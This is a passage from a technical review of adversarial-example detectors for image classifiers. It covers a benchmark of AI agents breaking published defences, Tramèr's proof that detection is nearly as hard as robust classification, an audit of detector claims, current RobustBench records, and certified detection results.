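Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) began to measure how well AI agents can break defences against adversarial examples. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, gives an agent a defence's code, and the agent must break the defence on its own. Some of the defences are written as exercises, with clean code that is easy to study. The others use the code researchers released with their papers.

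One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Another, built on a stronger language model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Success on tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on research code. Even at the lower rate, an agent could break some published defences without an expert to design the attack.

These figures date from early 2025. Agents have since become much better at long programming and research tasks, so current agents would probably break a larger share of the defences. The benchmark covers defences in general, and attacking a detector adds the problem of combining two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, in one loss. Human experts have often got this wrong.

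Many of the checks missing from the table, however, need no new ideas. They involve running the attack at several distortion limits, with more steps and a wider range of weights, adding selective and orthogonal descent, and training a substitute on separate data. Agents that can work with research code could do much of this before a detector is published. Finding a different goal for the attack, such as removing one pedestrian from both networks' outputs, requires more understanding of the particular detector.

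## Can a detector be much more robust than a classifier?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that letting a classifier reject adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly at most doubles the distortion it can resist, if computing time doesn't matter. Any classifier with a detector that resists every change up to a distortion of $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier without one that resists every change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

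### The proof

The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system $D$, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a natural image $x$ with true label $y$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the label $y$ or rejects. A classifier without a detector is robust on $x$ only if it gives the label $y$ to every image within its limit. Robust accuracy is the share of natural images on which a system is robust. It is zero for a system that rejects everything, because rejecting $x$ itself counts as a failure.

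Given such a system $D$, Tramèr builds a classifier $F$ that never rejects. For an incoming image $z$, which may be altered, $F$ does the following:

1. Run $D$ on $z$. If $D$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $D$ rejects $z$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $D$ accepts, and return the label that $D$ gives it.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose $D$ is robust on $x$ at $\varepsilon$, and an attacker changes $x$ into $z$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If $D$ accepts $z$, the label must be $y$, because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

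If $D$ rejects $z$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and $D$ accepts $x$. The search may stop at some other accepted image $w$ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,w)\;\le\; d(x,z)+d(z,w)\;\le\;\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

$D$ either rejects each image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ or labels it $y$. Since $D$ accepted $w$, it labeled $w$ as $y$, so $F$ returns the right label whichever accepted image it finds. $F$ is therefore robust at $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where $D$ is robust at $\varepsilon$. $F$ is also at least as accurate as $D$ on natural images, because it outputs the same label as $D$ whenever $D$ gives one.

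Suppose $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and one pixel in a photograph of a cat has the value 100. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 and raises this one to 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108 for that pixel, which include the original 100 and are all within 8 of it. If the attacker could change the pixel by 5, the search would need a radius of 5 to be sure of reaching the original. It could then stop at an image where the pixel differs from the original by 10, and the detector's guarantee doesn't extend that far.

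Error-correcting codes have the same property. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### Why the new classifier is too slow to use

The search in step 2 makes $F$ inefficient. At a radius of 4, most of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image have nine possible settings, so there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates. Gradient descent might find an accepted image quickly, but the proof requires a search that never misses one, and nobody knows how to guarantee that for a neural network.

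The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector that is more robust than every fast classifier. Recognising a natural image could be quick even if finding the nearest one is slow, much as checking a finished sudoku takes less work than solving it.

Tramèr still thinks such a detector would be surprising. The construction uses no new training data, and a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, and the failures occur on new images. The slow classifier also uses its extra computation only when it classifies an image, not during training, and in 2021 nobody knew how to use that computation to improve robustness.

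*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) makes that part of the argument less secure. It proves, under several cryptographic assumptions, that a defence which computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. The result comes from generative tasks, so it doesn't show that image classifiers would benefit.

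Limits on robust classifiers that hold regardless of computing time carry over to detectors. If no classifier can combine a certain natural accuracy with a certain robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$, no system with a detector can combine them at $2\varepsilon$. (The paper prints $\varepsilon/2$ here, but its own theorem gives $2\varepsilon$.)

### From a classifier back to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The defender rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it, and otherwise keeps the classifier's label. Suppose an altered image $z$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is accepted with a wrong label. Then every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ has that wrong label, including the midpoint between $x$ and $z$. The midpoint is also within $\varepsilon/2$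 of $x$, so the classifier was not robust on $x$.

Tramèr states this for any distance measure, but the proof requires a midpoint between two images, meaning an image within half their distance of both. A midpoint always exists for the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances, but not always when distance is the number of changed pixels. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no image is within 1.5 pixels of both.

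This detector also rejects natural images near a boundary, so its natural accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. A defender can approximate the detector quickly with a certified classifier, which can prove that its label is constant within some distance of an image. The defender rejects every image the classifier cannot certify, including some safe ones.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the converse to guide the design of a practical defence in *Two Heads are Better than One*. Their defender sees the whole batch of unlabelled, possibly altered test images before choosing a model. They report 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. But because of the factor of two, a figure with rejection at 8/255 should be compared with a classifier's figure at 4/255, where the record in 2021 was already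 about 79%.

### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. Most detector papers don't report robust accuracy directly, so he estimated it by subtracting three error rates from 100%. In a 2021 paper by Raghuram and colleagues, the classifier mislabelled 5% of natural CIFAR-10 images, and the detector wrongly rejected 20% of natural images and missed 19% of adversarial ones at an $L_2$ distance of 4. These rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56% at that distance, which by the theorem would imply a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

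Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best known at the time. The table shows those that also appear in other attack studies.

| Detector | Data set and limit | Claimed robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the limit, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Density and dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
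| One detector per class (Yin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Noise test (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Late principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Step count (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

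The paper describes all 12 implied classifiers as far better than the state of the art, which is too strong where the lead is 2 points. Some of these figures can only loosely be called claims, because many of the designers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The audit treats their detection rates as if they covered every possible attack.

On that reading, the tests were too weak. Most of the 14 papers included no attack designed for the detector, and those that did probably used a weak one. For instance, Raghuram and colleagues reported good results on MNIST at an $L_2$ distance of 8.9. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could submit the other digit instead.

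Passing the audit is weak evidence that a detector is robust. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise test, and Tramèr and colleagues had already cut its detection rate to zero in 2020.

### The comparison in 2026

A new detector should now be compared with the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers without detectors. The best CIFAR-10 classifier there labels 93.68% of natural images correctly and has 73.71% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% against the same perturbations. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best RobustBench figure is 42.66%. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 62.12% at 4/255.

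| Data set | Best robust accuracy without a detector | A detector that beats this figure at the limit below implies a new record |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% at 8/255 | 16/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% at 8/255 | 16/255 |
| ImageNet | 62.12% at 4/255 | 8/255 |

These figures were measured with particular attacks, so stronger attacks can only lower them. A model called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%. A MeanSparse model also holds the ImageNet record, which comes from the standard attacks and so may be slightly high. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Robust classifiers are also still less accurate on natural images. The ten most robust average 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 points below on ImageNet.

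Some old detector claims imply more robustness than the best classifiers have reached, even after several years of progress. The 80% claimed for the generative classifier implies at least 80% robust accuracy at 13/255, and therefore also at 8/255, where the record is 73.71%. The claim by Hendrycks and Gimpel implies at least 76% on ImageNet at 4/255, where the record is 62.12%. Attacks have since defeated both detectors.

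By the same arithmetic, the new results reported for RADAR on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 imply that a slow classifier exists with about 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, about 12 points above the record.

### Secrecy, small changes and patches

The theorem defines a system as failing on an image if any bad alteration exists within the limit, even one that nobody could find. It therefore describes the worst case, which an attacker with perfect knowledge comes closest to reaching. It does not show whether secrecy protects against other attackers in practice, although the transfer results suggest that secrecy gives little protection when the training recipe and similar data are public.

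The definition is also lenient in that it doesn't penalize rejecting an altered image, however small the alteration. A system could refuse to label a camera image with faint noise and still count as robust. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) therefore penalizes rejections, with a penalty at least as large for small changes as for large ones.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. If the attacker puts a patch in one corner and the search puts another in the opposite corner, the result differs from the original by two patches, and a guarantee against one patch does not apply. If the detector resists any two patches, the argument does work and yields a slow classifier that resists one.

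### Certified detection

For some networks, a computer can prove that no attack within the limit will succeed. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) trained a classifier with an extra rejection class so that such proofs would succeed as often as possible.

The basic method, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit can take when every pixel may move within the limit. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on the logits. The proof succeeds if, for every wrong class $k$,

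$$\min_{x'}\;\max\big(Z(x')_y - Z(x')_k,\;\; Z(x')_{\text{reject}} - Z(x')_k\big)\;\ge\; 0 ,$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within the limit. If the rejection logit is always at least 4 and a wrong class never exceeds 3, no attack can produce that wrong label undetected. The bounds grow looser with each layer, so the method fails to certify some images that are in fact safe.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several rejection classes because one may not cover every kind of altered image. Many of these classes would otherwise learn to catch the same images, so training penalizes underused classes. The paper's CIFAR-10 results appear to be the most recent for certified detection.

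| System | Limit | Accuracy on natural images | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection class | 8/255 | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| One rejection class | 8/255 | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| Several rejection classes | 8/255 | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| No rejection class | 16/255 | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| One rejection class | 16/255 | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| Several rejection classes | 16/255 | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Part of the gain from several classes comes from a slower, more precise proof method. With interval bounds alone, the same networks reach 38.6% and 35.4%.

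At 16/255, the system certifies 37.2% of images but labels only 33.8% correctly. This is possible only because the certificate also covers natural images that the network rejects before anyone alters them. Tramèr's definition counts those images as failures, so the certified share under that definition is at most 33.8%.

The 42.5% is doubtful for a different reason. Baharlouei and colleagues report that PGD succeeded on 60.3% of images in another test at 8/255, on a network with nearly the same natural accuracy. If 42.5% of images are provably safe, no attack can succeed on more than 57.5%. The two figures must come from different networks or different ways of counting.

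Earlier certified results closely fit the factor of two. Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 to the single-rejection-class system, which had 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the single-rejection-class system had 32% at 16/255. The match is suggestive but not strong evidence, because extra computation helps certification. With unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the limit.
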